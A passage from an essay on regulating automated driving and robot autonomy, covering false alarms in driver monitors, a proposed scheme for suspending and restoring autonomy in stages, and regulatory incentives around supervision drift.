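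False alarms are a problem even for a good monitor. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drivers have stopped supervising, and the monitor flags 90 percent of them and 3 percent of everyone else. It will flag 18 inattentive drivers and about 29 attentive ones. If each flag led to a suspension, most suspensions would be undeserved. Attentive drivers who lose a function may cover the camera or stop taking the warnings seriously. The obvious remedy is to start with something less disruptive, such as an extra check, and to suspend only drivers who fail it.

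ARC-2 follows the same principle. An early version of the idea would have limited a robot's autonomy according to its worst reading ever, but Eide and Holt point out that false readings would eventually take away all of that autonomy. If one hourly reading in 10,000 is falsely low, the chance of at least one in a year of continuous operation is about 58 percent. They therefore set a single low reading aside until a second reading or other evidence confirms it. The second reading should come from a different sensor, because a broken sensor may repeat the same error.

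Makers may also avoid collecting data that could lead to the loss of their permission. Eide and Holt think this is most likely if a suspension is permanent in practice, so they propose restoring autonomy in stages. The robot would first plan its actions while a person confirms each one that matters, then work under full supervision, and regain its autonomy after an audit. Makers would then lose less by being honest, but a company with no data would still avoid suspension. An approval could address that by requiring the data and treating any gap as a failed condition. The monthly reports that RDW requires from Tesla are a step in this direction.

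The hardest objection to approving the higher level is that it may reward drift. A company could let its customers stop supervising, wait until they depend on the system, and then ask a regulator to approve what they already do. A competitor that had kept its customers attentive would have sold a less convenient product for years and gained nothing. But refusing on principle would be wasteful if the higher level is safe. In the Swedish case, refusal would have kept radiologists doing readings that the trial suggests are unnecessary for screening.

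A regulator could reduce the reward by keeping the restriction in place while the company tests the higher level, and by not counting the habit's spread in the company's favor. This is easier if the company asks early. If the Swedish trial had found more missed cancers, the clinics could have gone back to two readings for everyone, because half of the women were still getting two. A carmaker whose customers have already stopped watching the road may find it much harder to go back.
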